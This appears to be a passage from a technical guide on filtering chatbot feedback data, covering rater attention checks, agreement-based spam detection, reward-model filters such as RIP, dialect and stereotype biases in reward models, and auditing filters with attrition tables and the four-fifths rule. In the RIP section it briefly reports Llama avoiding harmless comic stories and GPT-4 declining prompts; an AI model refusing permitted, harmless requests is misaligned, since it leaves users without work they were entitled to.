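In another experiment, on stories, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky kept 90 of 100 raters. The instructions warned raters that they could lose their pay if "your answers are unusually different from other survey respondents". Such a warning can suppress disagreement before any filter runs, because raters with unusual opinions have a financial reason to give the answers they expect from others.

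Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) kept 50 of 143 participants in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. Participants learned the rules of a simple delivery game, then judged pairs of short routes. The researchers removed 58 people who scored below 4.5 out of 7 on a comprehension quiz, a cut-off they chose after looking at a histogram of the scores. They removed another 35 who had at least once preferred a route in which the van hit a sheep.

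These rules are easier to defend than most, because the game had stated goals and hitting a sheep cost $50. But removing people for a single mistake, like dropping a user over one flagged message, gets harsher the more chances they have to make one. Someone who misclicks 5% of the time has a 40% chance of being removed within ten such choices. The sheep rule removed 41% of those who had passed the quiz, though it's impossible to tell how many had misclicked and how many hadn't understood the game.

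Milder checks can still remove a substantial share of participants. For *From Prompt to Product* (2025), Ortiz, Hill and colleagues recruited 282 people and set no technical requirements, because they wanted a broad range of users. After they applied time limits and a control question with a known answer, 205 remained. The time limits excluded people who took too long as well as people who rushed, so slow readers may have been more likely to be removed from that range.

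### Who fails attention checks

An attention check is a question with an obvious correct answer, such as an instruction to select "strongly agree". Its big advantage over other ways of scoring raters is that it doesn't depend on their opinions. People who fail one are also more likely to rush through the rest of a survey, according to research cited in *Characterizing low effort responding among young African adults recruited via Facebook advertising*.

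People often fail these checks, and the failure rate varies widely from one check to another. One question early in a US survey removed 1,649 of 3,465 people, according to *Antidiscrimination Interventions, Political Ads on Transgender Rights, and Public Opinion*. In *Perceptions of science, science communication, and climate change attitudes in 68 countries*, 4% of those who reached the first check failed it, and 24% of those who reached the second failed that one. When failure rates differ this much within one survey, people can't be divided neatly into careful and careless.

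People who fail these checks also differ from those who pass, but the differences vary between surveys. In the 68-country survey, failures were frequent in Brazil, India and Türkiye and much rarer in Romania, Uruguay and the United Kingdom. The researchers describe younger, male and less educated people as typically prone to fail. In the US survey behind *Understanding, Trusting, and Applying Scientific Insights to Improve Your Health*, those who failed were younger and had lower incomes, but did not differ significantly in gender or education. *Data Quality and Study Compliance Among College Students Across 2 Recruitment Sources* found no link between failure and age or gender among US students, but students who identified as Black or African American were more likely to fail at least one check.

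People who fail such checks may also differ in mental health and attention from those who pass. *Standard experimental paradigm designs and data exclusion practices in cognitive psychology* compared 33 people who failed its checks with 919 who met every criterion for inclusion. The groups differed significantly on 8 of 10 questionnaires, including those on ADHD, autism and anxiety. This is weak evidence because one group had only 33 people, and carelessness alone could have produced some of the differences. Someone who clicks at random will score near the middle of an ADHD questionnaire, while most careful people score low.

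Removing people who fail checks doesn't always improve the data much. In the student study, 55 of 407 people failed at least one check. Dropping them barely changed the consistency of answers to related questions. For the questions on worry, a common measure of consistency went from 0.931 to 0.935. Someone who gives the same answer to everything can also look very consistent on this measure. Still, a developer should check what the data would gain before removing 14% of raters.

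### When a minority looks careless

Agreement scores are riskier than attention checks because they judge raters' reliability by their opinions. Suppose raters label answers as acceptable or unacceptable, and everyone misclicks 10% of the time. A minority of 20% holds the opposite view from the majority on 40% of the items, and the developer treats the majority's view as the correct label.

Majority members agree with that label 90% of the time. Minority members also agree 90% of the time on the 60% of items where the groups share a view. On the other 40%, they agree only when they misclick, which is 10% of the time:

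0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58

A minority member therefore agrees with the majority label 58% of the time, and someone who clicks at random agrees 50% of the time. If the developer requires 70% agreement, the whole minority fails, given enough items to measure agreement accurately. With only 20 items, luck lets a few through:

| Rater | Expected agreement | Chance of passing a 70% cut-off on 20 items |
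|---|---|---|
| Majority member | 90% | More than 99% |
| Minority member | 58% | 7% |
| Random clicker | 50% | 6% |

The filter treats careful people with a minority view almost exactly like people who never read the question. It also makes the data look better by overstating agreement. On the disputed items, 80% of the raters hold the majority's view, and 74% of the original labels match it. After the filter removes the minority, 90% of the remaining labels do.

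Lowering the cut-off helps only a little. If each rater labels 100 items, a cut-off of 54% would keep about 93% of the minority, but also about 24% of the random clickers. The minority would be even harder to protect if the groups disagreed more often. Its members' average agreement with the majority label would fall below the 70% cut-off if they disagreed on more than a quarter of the items, and would match the random clickers' if they disagreed on half.

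Some careless raters easily pass a filter based on agreement with the majority. If the majority label is "acceptable" on 75% of the items, a rater who clicks "acceptable" every time agrees with the majority 75% of the time, which is enough to pass the 70% cut-off that removes the careful minority.

Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, found both problems in real data. They used two datasets in which earlier researchers had identified spammers through checks that drew on several kinds of evidence. One dataset had 123 people who rated harmful language, 15% of them spammers. The other had 207 crowdworkers who answered questions about their work, 19% of them spammers. Fleisig and colleagues then tested three methods that use only people's answers. One averages each person's agreement with every other rater. CrowdTruth also measures agreement but makes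 allowances for ambiguous items. MACE estimates how likely each person is to give the true answer, and which answers they tend to give when they don't.

All three often removed people who disagreed instead of spammers. On the crowdworker survey, none classified people more accurately than keeping everyone. On the harmful-language data, MACE and average agreement did slightly better than keeping everyone, but only when they removed just the lowest-scoring few percent. When more than about 5% of raters were removed, every method moved the average answer further from that of the genuine raters.

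The methods failed partly because they are designed for spammers who answer at random. When Fleisig and colleagues added simulated raters who clicked at random, all three methods detected them. But most real spammers answered much like everybody else, and those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. The two agreement-based methods couldn't detect simulated raters who always chose the most common answer. MACE detected them perfectly in one dataset but did badly in the other.

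Fleisig and colleagues considered 22 datasets but could use only these two, mostly because researchers rarely keep or publish what spammers wrote. The 5% figure is therefore not a general rule, but it suggests that a developer who removes half of a group of raters for unusual answers is probably removing genuine opinions.

### A quality score for ordinary users

Attention checks are hard to use with people who are chatting for their own purposes. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better, but the developer doesn't choose the question and may not know the correct answer. In October 2025, *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li) proposed a way to score these users. The developer generates the two answers with different models, A and B, and records how often each user picks A's answer.

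Let μ be the share of comparisons in which people in general prefer A, and let η be a user's attentiveness, from 0 for someone who clicks at random to 1 for someone who pays full attention. Then

P(user picks A) = 1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

The developer can't observe η, so Cai and Li estimate it with the expectation-maximization algorithm. It starts with a guess about how attentiveness varies across users. It then uses that guess and each user's choices to calculate how likely each level of attentiveness is for that user. It revises the guess to fit these results and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize. The developer can then keep users who have at least a 95% chance of exceeding a chosen level of attentiveness.

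The method works if attentive people share the same overall preference for A. It has no way to represent someone who reads carefully and prefers B. If people in general choose A 74% of the time, different users would look like this:

| User | Picks A | Attentiveness that fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Shares the general preference and always pays attention | 74% | 1 |
| Shares it but pays attention half the time | 62% | 0.5 |
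| Clicks at random | 50% | 0 |
| Likes A for code and B for stories, and asks for both equally | 50% | 0 |
| Strongly prefers B's style | 10% | 0 |
| Strongly prefers A's style | 90% | 1 |

A person who picks B in 45 of 50 comparisons is clearly not clicking at random, since chance would favor B that heavily only about twice in a billion attempts. Fitting these choices would require a negative attentiveness, but the lowest value the formula allows is zero, so this user gets the worst possible score, while someone who picks A just as often gets the best.

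Cai and Li recognize part of the problem and suggest grouping prompts by topic. This would help the person who likes A for code and B for stories, because each preference would show up separately, but it wouldn't help someone who prefers B everywhere. They also suggest that a developer could estimate μ from a few dozen comparisons labeled by engineers or language experts, but then a user would count as attentive partly for sharing the labelers' taste.

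Their experiments couldn't detect this harm because all 400 simulated users had the same taste. Each user made 50 comparisons, and the same reward model determined every attentive choice. Keeping the 80% of users with the highest scores raised the trained model's win rate against the original by 1 to 6 percentage points in the main tests. This is good evidence that the method can find random clickers among users who share the same taste, but real users disagree about length, tone and much else.

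A developer could change the formula to allow negative values of η and remove only users whose choices look random. That would keep the person who consistently prefers B, but it would still remove someone whose preferences happen to balance out.

### Telling disagreement from carelessness

Careful raters in the minority may often disagree with the majority, but they usually agree with each other. In the example with 10% misclicks, two members of the minority give the same answer 82% of the time, as do two members of the majority. A random clicker matches any other rater only 50% of the time. A developer can therefore identify random clickers by measuring agreement within each group, while keeping both groups.

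*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) turns this idea into a statistical model. It resembles MACE, but each item can have a different true label for each group. Raters get low scores for departing from their own group's view rather than from the view of all raters.

Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on simulated data much like the example, with 150 raters split 80/20 between the two groups and five labels per item. As the share of disputed items grew, the older methods got worse at recovering the minority's views, while NUTMEG stayed accurate for both groups. The correlation between raters' estimated and true reliability was 0.81 for NUTMEG and 0.58 for MACE.

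Recovering a small group's views still takes a lot of data. When the minority made up 30% of raters, five labels per item were enough to recover its views with 92% accuracy. At 10%, it would have taken more than 15 labels per item, because many items had few or no labels from the minority. In their experiment with real data, Ivey and colleagues removed groups that supplied 5% or less of the labels, so even this method excluded the smallest groups.

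On real data, models trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted each group's ratings of politeness better than models trained on the alternatives, but there was no significant difference for offensiveness. Knowing a rater's group helps only if people in the group tend to agree, and Ivey and colleagues think that disagreement about offensiveness in that dataset didn't follow age, gender, race or education.

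Using NUTMEG also requires knowing who belongs to which group. WildChat's users never gave their age or race, and asking chatbot users for such details creates a privacy risk. Ivey and colleagues suggest that a developer could group people by how they rate instead, but they haven't tested this. Several spammers who repeat the same answer could then look like a minority with a shared opinion, because they would agree with each other perfectly.

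Fleisig and colleagues recommend judging raters by evidence other than their opinions, such as the time they spent on a task or their answers to questions that have a clear right answer. This evidence has its own biases, as the attention checks show, but it doesn't directly penalize anyone for holding a minority view. For ordinary chatbot users, where test questions are impractical, a developer could combine timing with signs of mechanical clicking, such as always choosing the answer on the left. Someone who always prefers model B would pass that check if the service randomizes the order of the answers.

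## Scoring feedback with reward models

A reward model can filter feedback as well as learn from it. The developer uses it to score both answers in each preference pair and keeps the pair only if the scores pass fixed cut-offs. This record-level filter has the best evidence of any step in Jin and colleagues' pipeline, because they tested it directly by comparing filtered and unfiltered rewrites. But it can discard a complaint because the reward model gives a higher score to the answer the user disliked.

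### The RIP method

The filter has four steps:

1. Take a request and two answers to it, one of them marked as preferred.
2. Give the reward model the request with each answer in turn, and record the two scores.
3. Measure the rejected answer's score, its length, and the gap between the two scores.
4. Keep the pair if all three measurements pass their cut-offs, and otherwise discard it.

In *R.I.P* (Rejecting Instruction Preferences), Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) designed this version to remove bad prompts. They reasoned that unclear prompts produce poor answers, so a low score for the rejected answer suggests a bad prompt. They also expected answers to unclear prompts to vary more, with scores further apart, because the model has to guess what the user meant. They treated length as another sign of quality because earlier studies had linked longer answers, including rejected ones, to better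 results after training.

In the test, Llama 3.1 8B wrote 64 answers to each of 20,000 opening requests from WildChat. The reward model ArmoRM scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each request became a preference pair. Among cut-offs at each quartile, the median worked best. The rejected answer had to be at least 1,878 characters long and score at least 0.126, and the gap between the two scores could be at most 0.042. (The paper gives no unit for length, but characters fit its other figures.) In total, 4,538 pairs (23%) passed. Only an eighth would have passed if the three measurements had been unrelated, so the three rules partly remove the same pairs.

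Yu and colleagues then trained models with and without the filter. The table shows the change in score on three benchmarks:

| Model and data | Pairs kept | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, WildChat | 4,538 of 20,000 | 48.4 to 57.8 | 37.9 to 43.1 | 41.5 to 45.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, WildChat | 17,725 of 40,000 | 54.3 to 67.7 | 70.5 to 82.9 | 55.3 to 58.8 |
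| Llama 3.1 8B, WildChat, scores from a large language model | 5,999 of 16,837 | 40.1 to 44.3 | 41.1 to 42.5 | 42.5 to 43.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HelpSteer2, scores from people | 5,081 of 10,161 | 25.2 to 34.6 | 26.8 to 35.0 | 37.1 to 39.5 |

The filter helped in every setup, but some of its three rules contributed more than others. In the first row, the gap rule removed a third of the pairs that had passed the other two rules and raised each benchmark score by less than a point. On HelpSteer2, where people rated the answers, the best filter used only a minimum length of 1,303.

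Keeping pairs with long rejected answers could have made the trained model wordier. With the filter, the model's average AlpacaEval answer fell from 2,134 to 2,048 characters on WildChat but rose from 1,733 to 1,941 on HelpSteer2. Many of the benchmarks' prompts are difficult, so the scores probably wouldn't reflect any harm to people who want a quick reply to a simple question.

### What the cut-offs removed

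Much of what RIP removed was probably junk. GPT-4 Turbo rated about 32% of the original prompts as low quality, and RIP removed all of them. One group it removed was 804 pieces of film-style dialogue with no instruction.

However, the filter also removed a group of 646 requests that were perfectly clear. Each contained a message and asked for a reply to send in a discussion, "VERY SHORT, CONCISE & CLEAR". The answers were short because the user wanted them short. Yu and colleagues suggest that such replies give the model less to learn from, which is a reasonable argument about their training value but doesn't make them bad requests. (They all share a template, so they may come from very few people.)

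Another 466 prompts mostly asked for comic stories about fictional characters, such as one in which Shrek's farting kills the fish in a bog. Llama tended to avoid writing these in detail, so the rejected answers were short and scored badly. The filter also removed every prompt that GPT-4 had declined at least once in three attempts, about 12% of the total. A developer may be glad to lose many of those, but the filter also treats a refusal to write a harmless silly story as a sign of a bad request, when the person who asked has good reason to complain.

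The gap rule removed short technical requests such as "alignment in excel vb.net". Yu and colleagues suggest that prompts with large gaps help training less because they are too vague, but say that these prompts aren't necessarily low quality. People who use a chatbot like a search engine write many requests like this.

### The same cut-offs applied to complaints

Jin and colleagues kept the length cut-off of 1,878 and chose new score cut-offs for Athene-RM-8B, which uses a different scale. They also discarded any rewrite that scored below the original answer, on the assumption that feedback that lowers the score is harmful. Since the original is the rejected answer in their pairs, this gives four rules:

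| Rule | Good feedback it can discard |
|---|---|
| The rewrite scores at least as high as the original | A request for something the reward model scores poorly |
| The original has at least 1,878 characters | A complaint about a short answer |
| The original scores at least −1 | A complaint about a terrible answer |
| The rewrite scores at most 1 above the original | A complaint that led to a big improvement |

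The last rule made more sense in RIP, where the model wrote both answers to the same request and the gap between their scores measured how much its answers varied. In the WildChat pipeline, Llama wrote one answer before the complaint and the other in response to it, so a large gap may just mean that the complaint was useful. If a user points out that some code deletes the wrong files, and the corrected answer scores 1.5 points higher, the filter discards the pair.

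The first and last rules together keep only rewrites that score between 0 and 1 above the original. If Athene's scores follow the Bradley-Terry model from the first section, this range corresponds to a predicted 50% to 73% chance that the rewrite is preferred. The filter therefore discards complaints that Athene's scores strongly support, as well as those they contradict.

The length rule doesn't quite fit this setting either. The figure of 1,878 was the median for the worst of 64 answers to an opening request, whereas here the rejected answer is an ordinary reply from any point in a conversation. Jin and colleagues don't say how many pairs the rule removed. Someone who finds a 900-character answer too short always fails it, while someone who finds a 3,000-character answer too long always passes. Taken alone, the rule therefore favors people who want shorter answers, but the comparison between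 rewrite and original may favor those who want longer ones.

### A request for a shorter answer

Suppose a user asks how to stop a tap from dripping and gets 2,600 characters about washers, valves and water pressure. The user types "too long, just give me the steps", and Llama cuts the answer to 700 characters. The filter might then produce these scores (the numbers are made up):

| What the reward model sees about the user | Original | Rewrite | Result |
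|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9 | 0.4 | Discarded, because the rewrite scores lower |
| "Prefers short, direct answers" | 0.6 | 0.9 | Kept |

In the first row, the reward model's score overrides the user's feedback. This risk is realistic. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) cites research finding that reward models can learn to favor length for its own sake. If the same user had once asked for more detail about something else, that pair would have been more likely to pass the filter, and the training data would make the user appear to prefer long answers.

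Jin and colleagues tried to prevent this by giving the reward model a summary of the user's preferences, called a persona. They describe the score as depending on the conversation so far, the answer and the persona. The user's complaint comes after the answer, so it seems to affect the score only if the persona mentions it. If a user has had three conversations, one remark about length could easily appear in the persona's list of up to five preferences, but it might not if they have had ninety.

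A reward model's scores can depend heavily on whether its input includes the user's complaint. Liu and colleagues took LMSYS conversations in which a user had objected to an answer, and compared that answer with the chatbot's next one. The reward model scored the later answer higher 58% of the time when its input included the complaint, but only 25% of the time when it didn't. A filter that discards later answers scoring below the original would therefore remove about 42% of them with the complaint included and 75% without it. Rewrites should score better, because each is a complete answer to the original request, while the chatbot's next message may make sense only as a reply to the complaint.

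A persona is a weaker clue than the complaint itself, but some evidence suggests that it works. Jin and colleagues trained one model on answers that Athene had ranked using personas and another on answers ranked without them. On their test with real users' requests, the first model won 61.0% of comparisons on personalization and 51.3% overall, while the second won 52.7% and 47.9%.

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) found much weaker effects. It put descriptions such as "I was born as a female" before survey questions and checked whether reward models then favored the answers such people actually give. The descriptions barely changed the scores, and most models matched the groups better without them. Jin and colleagues' result is more relevant here because it comes from Athene and concerns how people want a chatbot to respond, whereas Elle tested seven older models with demographic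 labels. However, Jin and colleagues don't report how many rewrites the filter kept only because of the persona.

### How often a reward model agrees with people

The reward model Athene-RM-8B picks the same answer as the human voter 64.6% of the time on Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a 2024 test that includes votes from Chatbot Arena. Random guessing would match 50% of the time.

No judge could reach 100%, because people disagree with each other. OpenAI's contractors for InstructGPT, an early model trained on human preferences, agreed with one another about 73% of the time. In a 2023 study of MT-bench by Zheng and colleagues, people agreed 81% of the time, excluding ties. If two random people agree 73% of the time, a judge that always chose the more popular answer would match between 73% and 84% of individual choices. The lower figure applies if people are unanimous on some prompts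 and evenly split on the rest, and the higher one if they split in the same proportion on every prompt. Athene falls short of both, but the comparison is rough because OpenAI screened its contractors, while anybody can vote on Chatbot Arena.

Even a judge this weak can improve a dataset. Suppose 700 of 1,000 rewrites are real improvements, and the judge correctly classifies 64.6% of both the good and the bad ones. It keeps 452 good rewrites and 106 bad ones, which raises the share of good ones from 70% to 81%. It also discards 248 good rewrites, which is acceptable if the mistakes are spread evenly across people.

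If the judge agrees with one group more often than another, the same overall accuracy can reverse a result. In the first section's example, 55% of users prefer short answers. Suppose the judge agrees with 56% of their choices and 75% of everybody else's. It still agrees with about 64.6% of all choices, but if it keeps only the feedback it agrees with, users who prefer short answers supply 48% of what remains.

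This kind of imbalance is likely whenever a reward model filters feedback from users whose tastes differ from those of the people whose feedback trained it. New feedback passes more easily if it resembles the old feedback, so the earlier raters' preferences can keep influencing training after their own data is no longer used.

### Whose preferences reward models favor

To check whether reward models make more errors on some dialects than others, Mire and colleagues tested 17 models on 1,843 examples from RewardBench, a standard test in which the model has to pick the better of two answers. They then used a rule-based program to rewrite the prompts and answers in African American Language and ran the test again. Every model was less accurate on the rewritten examples, by 4 points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One model correctly preferred a refusal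 when the question was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" but preferred an answer that gave a PIN when the question was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

Some of the drop may come from the rewriting itself. In an earlier evaluation, linguistics students who spoke African American Language rated the program's output only about 3 out of 5 for naturalness. On 2,365 pairs of human-written texts with the same meaning, six reward models gave mainstream English significantly higher scores, nine favored African American Language and two showed no clear preference.

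Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, used a design closer to a feedback filter, in which the user writes the request and a model writes the answers. Ten reward models scored the same correct answer to the same problem, once with the problem in Standard American English and once in African American Language. Eight had a significant average difference, but its direction depended on the subject:

| Type of problem | Average difference in score | Dialect with the higher score |
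|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 0.43 | Standard American English |
| Math | 0.04 (not significant) | Standard American English |
| Logic | 0.08 | African American Language |
| Planning | 0.14 | African American Language |

Which dialect a reward model favored also depended on the underlying model. One reward model from the research institute Ai2, built on a basic version of Llama 8B, favored Standard American English by 0.41, while another, built on the instruction-tuned version, favored African American Language by 0.19. The effects by type of problem were small, at most a quarter of a standard deviation.

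A small effect can still matter near a cut-off. If the wording of a request shifts both answers' scores equally, the shift cancels out when the filter compares them, but it can push the original answer below the required minimum of −1. For example, an answer that scores −0.8 after a request in one dialect would score −1.23 if another dialect lowered it by 0.43, and the filter would drop the pair. Athene has its own scale, so the real shift could be larger or smaller. Adding a fixed bonus for each dialect wouldn't correct the shift, because its direction varies by topic.

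Reward models also differ in how closely they match people's opinions. In the 2025 study, Elle had seven of them score each possible answer to 493 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys. A version of the Bradley-Terry formula for several answers then turned the scores for each question into shares:

share for one answer = exp(its score) / sum of exp(score) over all the answers

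Elle compared these shares with the real answers of 60 demographic groups. Some reward models were closer to people's answers overall than others, but the ranking of groups by closeness was similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.67. The models were closest to people from the American South and people with less formal education. Averaging several reward models may therefore leave the same groups at a disadvantage. But a score for a survey answer is only indirect evidence of how a reward model treats a complaint, and most of the data dates from 2024.

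A high score on RewardBench, a standard test, doesn't rule out social bias. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) ran 27 models on several tests, including one in which the model chooses between a stereotypical sentence and one that contradicts the stereotype. Models with higher RewardBench scores more often avoided stereotypes about race and religion (correlations of 0.56 and 0.52). For gender, the correlation was −0.37 and not statistically significant. Of the 16 models built specifically as reward models, 12 significantly favored gender stereotypes and none favored the opposite.

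The bias measured in ArmoRM, the reward model behind most of the RIP results, depends heavily on the test. ArmoRM scored the stereotypical sentence higher in about two thirds of the gender pairs. On another test, which changes only the pronoun in sentences about people's jobs, it scored the female version higher almost as often as the male version. Averages can also hide bias. Skywork-8B looked nearly neutral overall because it scored stereotypes about gender and jobs higher but those about race and religion lower, and the two effects canceled out.

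Ghazaryan and Dönmez also found that avoiding stereotypes can make a reward model perform worse. Of the five models they examined in detail, InternLM2-7B avoided stereotypes most. In 56% of cases, it scored an irrelevant sentence above a stereotypical one that fitted the context. With a different prompt, it behaved like the other four.

In a feedback filter, such a preference could remove feedback from the people who object to it. If a user complains that a story assumed the nurse was a woman, and the reward model scores the original story above the corrected one, the filter drops the complaint from training. None of these studies measures how often this happens. Athene isn't among the reward models in the dialect and survey studies or the five that Ghazaryan and Dönmez examined in detail, so its biases remain unclear.

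### Does user feedback tell a model anything new?

Letting a reward model overrule users' complaints would do little harm if the complaints were mostly noise, and Liu and colleagues found some evidence that they are. They took 1,000 complaints from each of two datasets, LMSYS and WildChat, and had a stronger model write two new answers for each. One was based on the original request alone, and the other also drew on the complaint and the answer that prompted it. On LMSYS, a reward model scored the answer that used the complaint higher just 19% of the time, and only 48% of the time even when the complaint was included in the reward model's input.

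Training on answers that used the complaints helped on MT-bench, which has short questions written by people, but not on the longer, more complex requests in WildBench. Liu and colleagues concluded that feedback is useful for understanding users but noisy as training data.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the evaluation was at fault. In their first experiment, they planted four kinds of error separately in 500 good answers, making 2,000 faulty ones. One kind removed a crucial detail, such as the condition that stops a database command from deleting every user. They then asked a model to improve each faulty answer, with or without simulated feedback. Their second experiment used 1,000 real complaints from public chatbot conversations.

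They measured two things. One AI check asked whether the new answer had fixed the problem. Another judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, saw both new answers and chose the better one or declared a tie. The last column below covers only the cases where the answer written with feedback fixed the problem and the other one didn't:

| Errors and model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge chose the only corrected answer |
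|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Planted errors, Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% | 80.9% |
| Real complaints, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real complaints, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 54% |

Feedback helped both models in both experiments, yet the judge often failed to choose the corrected answer. Over all the real complaints, including those where both answers fixed the problem, it preferred the answers written without feedback. A study that relied on this judge alone would have concluded that feedback made the answers worse. (The 34% doesn't mean that the judge chose the uncorrected answer in the other 66% of cases, since some of those were presumably ties.)

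The evidence from planted errors is strong because the researchers knew what was wrong with each answer. People who checked a sample of the results agreed closely with the AI check (kappa of 0.81, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The results for real complaints are much less certain, because the kappa was only 0.24. The check was also based on whether the new answer had addressed the complaint, which favors an answer written with the complaint in view. If the user was wrong, an answer could pass by repeating the user's mistake.

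Before they started, Don-Yehiya and colleagues also had a model discard any real complaint that wouldn't apply to everyone who asked the same question, such as a request to make a pasta recipe vegan. This removed just over half of the feedback. Their results therefore cover faults that would bother anyone, and provide little evidence about differences in taste, which are the main reason to worry about who gets filtered out.

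The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because complaints can contain information that a model lacks and still be a poor way to raise a benchmark score. In Liu and colleagues' data, the reward model's score depended heavily on whether its input included the complaint, which fits the argument that a judge without that information undervalues the answer. The argument explains their training results less well. MT-bench and WildBench also use AI judges, but their prompts have no connection to the users who complained, so a model could learn what those users wanted without scoring higher.

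### When a model vets people's feedback

Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that a judge model was less accurate when it needed feedback to fix the error being judged. They had Gemini 3 Flash judge pairs of answers by Qwen3-8B in which only the answer written with feedback had fixed a planted error. Gemini chose correctly 87.7% of the time when it could fix the same error without feedback, but only 72.2% of the time when it needed feedback.

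A filter with these error rates would discard 28% of the corrections that the model couldn't have made alone, which are the most useful, and 12% of those that it could have. A stronger judge would presumably make fewer mistakes about facts and code, but it couldn't work out through skill alone that a particular person wants a vegan recipe or a shorter answer. The person's complaint may be the only evidence of such preferences.

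Developers still need to check rewrites, since Llama may misread a complaint or break something that worked. A narrower check would show the judge the complaint and ask whether the rewrite did what the user wanted without introducing new errors, instead of asking which answer is better. In the tap example, the 700-character version would pass because it is shorter and still contains the steps. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a similar check that agreed poorly with people on real complaints, so a developer would have to test this one on a sample first. The developer would also still need a separate safety rule for complaints about refusals.

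## How to audit a filter for bias

An audit compares the people and feedback that enter a filter with those that remain. Counting both groups shows whom the filter removes. To find out whether the removals matter, a developer also has to learn what the removed people wanted and, ideally, train a second model with their feedback restored.

### Counting who is left

An attrition table lists how many people and records remain after each filter, broken down by group. Jin and colleagues didn't publish one for their pipeline.

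Suppose a chatbot service has 10,000 users who mostly type on phones and 10,000 who mostly type on computers. It runs four filters in a row, with these made-up results:

| After this filter | Phone users left | Computer users left | Ratio for this filter | Ratio so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 6,800 | 8,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Minimum activity | 4,624 | 6,400 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Bot check | 3,144 | 5,120 | 0.85 | 0.61 |
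| Reward model | 2,138 | 4,096 | 0.85 | 0.52 |

The language filter keeps 68% of phone users and 80% of computer users, and dividing the first selection rate by the second gives 0.85. Each later filter keeps the same shares of the people who reach it. The ratio for the whole pipeline is therefore

0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.52

A phone user is about half as likely as a computer user to end up in the training data. If phone users made up 55% of the service, they would be only 39% of the people left after filtering. By a common rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.80 between two groups' pass rates is a warning sign. Each of the four filters passes that test on its own, but their combined ratio falls below 0.80 after the second filter. A company where a different team checks each filter could easily miss this.

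The multiplication works only if each rate is calculated from the people who reached that filter. Ratios from separate tests on the raw data can mislead because filters overlap. Suppose two filters would each remove 32% of all phone users and 20% of all computer users. If they remove exactly the same people, the combined ratio stays at 0.85. If they remove different people, 36% of phone users and 60% of computer users are left, and the ratio is 0.60. The safest approach is to run the filters in their real order and count who is left after each one.

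The table should count both records and people, and it should start before any data is lost. For example, an audit that began with the standard release of WildChat-1M would miss everyone whose conversations the toxicity detectors had already removed.

A fair filter can still produce a low ratio. If half of the accounts in one group are scripts, a perfect bot filter will keep only half of that group. To check for this, the developer can have people label a random sample of what the filter removed from each group, then recalculate the ratio using only genuine feedback.

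### The four-fifths rule

The 0.80 threshold comes from US employment law, specifically the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. If one group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's, the agencies generally treat the gap as evidence of adverse impact. A review under the guidelines starts with the whole hiring process and examines the separate steps only if the overall result shows a problem. The same order makes sense for a series of feedback filters.

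The US government is abandoning the guidelines. Federal personnel regulations stopped referring to them on July 31, 2026, according to NT Lakis' *OPM removes uniform guidelines references from federal hiring regulations*. The Justice Department had concluded in June that the guidelines' approach conflicts with Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission also plans to rescind them and has sent its proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The government's agenda projected a final decision in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. The guidelines never covered training data, so developers can still use four-fifths as a convention, but it has little authority.

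The four-fifths threshold also has no connection to the point at which a filter reverses the result. If a share p of users holds the majority view, the majority becomes a minority once the ratio of its retention rate to the minority's falls below (1 − p) / p. For a 55% majority, that point is 0.82, as in the first section's example, so a filter with a ratio of 0.81 passes the four-fifths test and still reverses the result. For a 51% majority, it is 0.96.

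Small groups cause a different problem. About 0.6% of WildChat's addresses survived Jin and colleagues' filters, and at that rate a group with 5,000 addresses would have about 30 survivors. When few people survive, the 95% range for a ratio is roughly

ratio × exp(±1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b))

where a and b are the numbers of survivors in the two groups. With 30 survivors in one group and about 1,240 in the other, chance alone could produce a ratio anywhere from 0.70 to 1.44, even if the filters treated both groups exactly alike. The early steps of a pipeline have more survivors, so an audit can measure their ratios more precisely.

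### Moving the cut-offs

The same filter can pass or fail depending on where the developer sets its cut-off. Suppose a model scores people's feedback, and the scores in two groups follow bell curves of the same width. Group B's average is a quarter of a standard deviation lower, about the largest gap that Elle found between dialects for any type of problem. These are the selection rates at four cut-offs:

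| Kept from group A | Kept from group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 84.9% | 0.94 |
| 50% | 40.1% | 0.80 |
| 10% | 6.3% | 0.63 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.50 |

The gap between the groups is the same in every row. A strict cut-off keeps only the top end of each curve, where a small shift in the average changes the ratio most. An audit should therefore report the ratio at several cut-offs, including the one in use.

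Developers should also check whose feedback is restored as they loosen the rules. They can lower an activity minimum from three conversations to two and then to one, and record the languages, devices and requests of the users restored at each step. In Jin and colleagues' pipeline, the equivalent for preference pairs would be lowering the minimum length of the rejected answer from 1,878 to 1,000. If most of the restored pairs came from users who had asked for more detail, the old cut-off was removing complaints about short answers.

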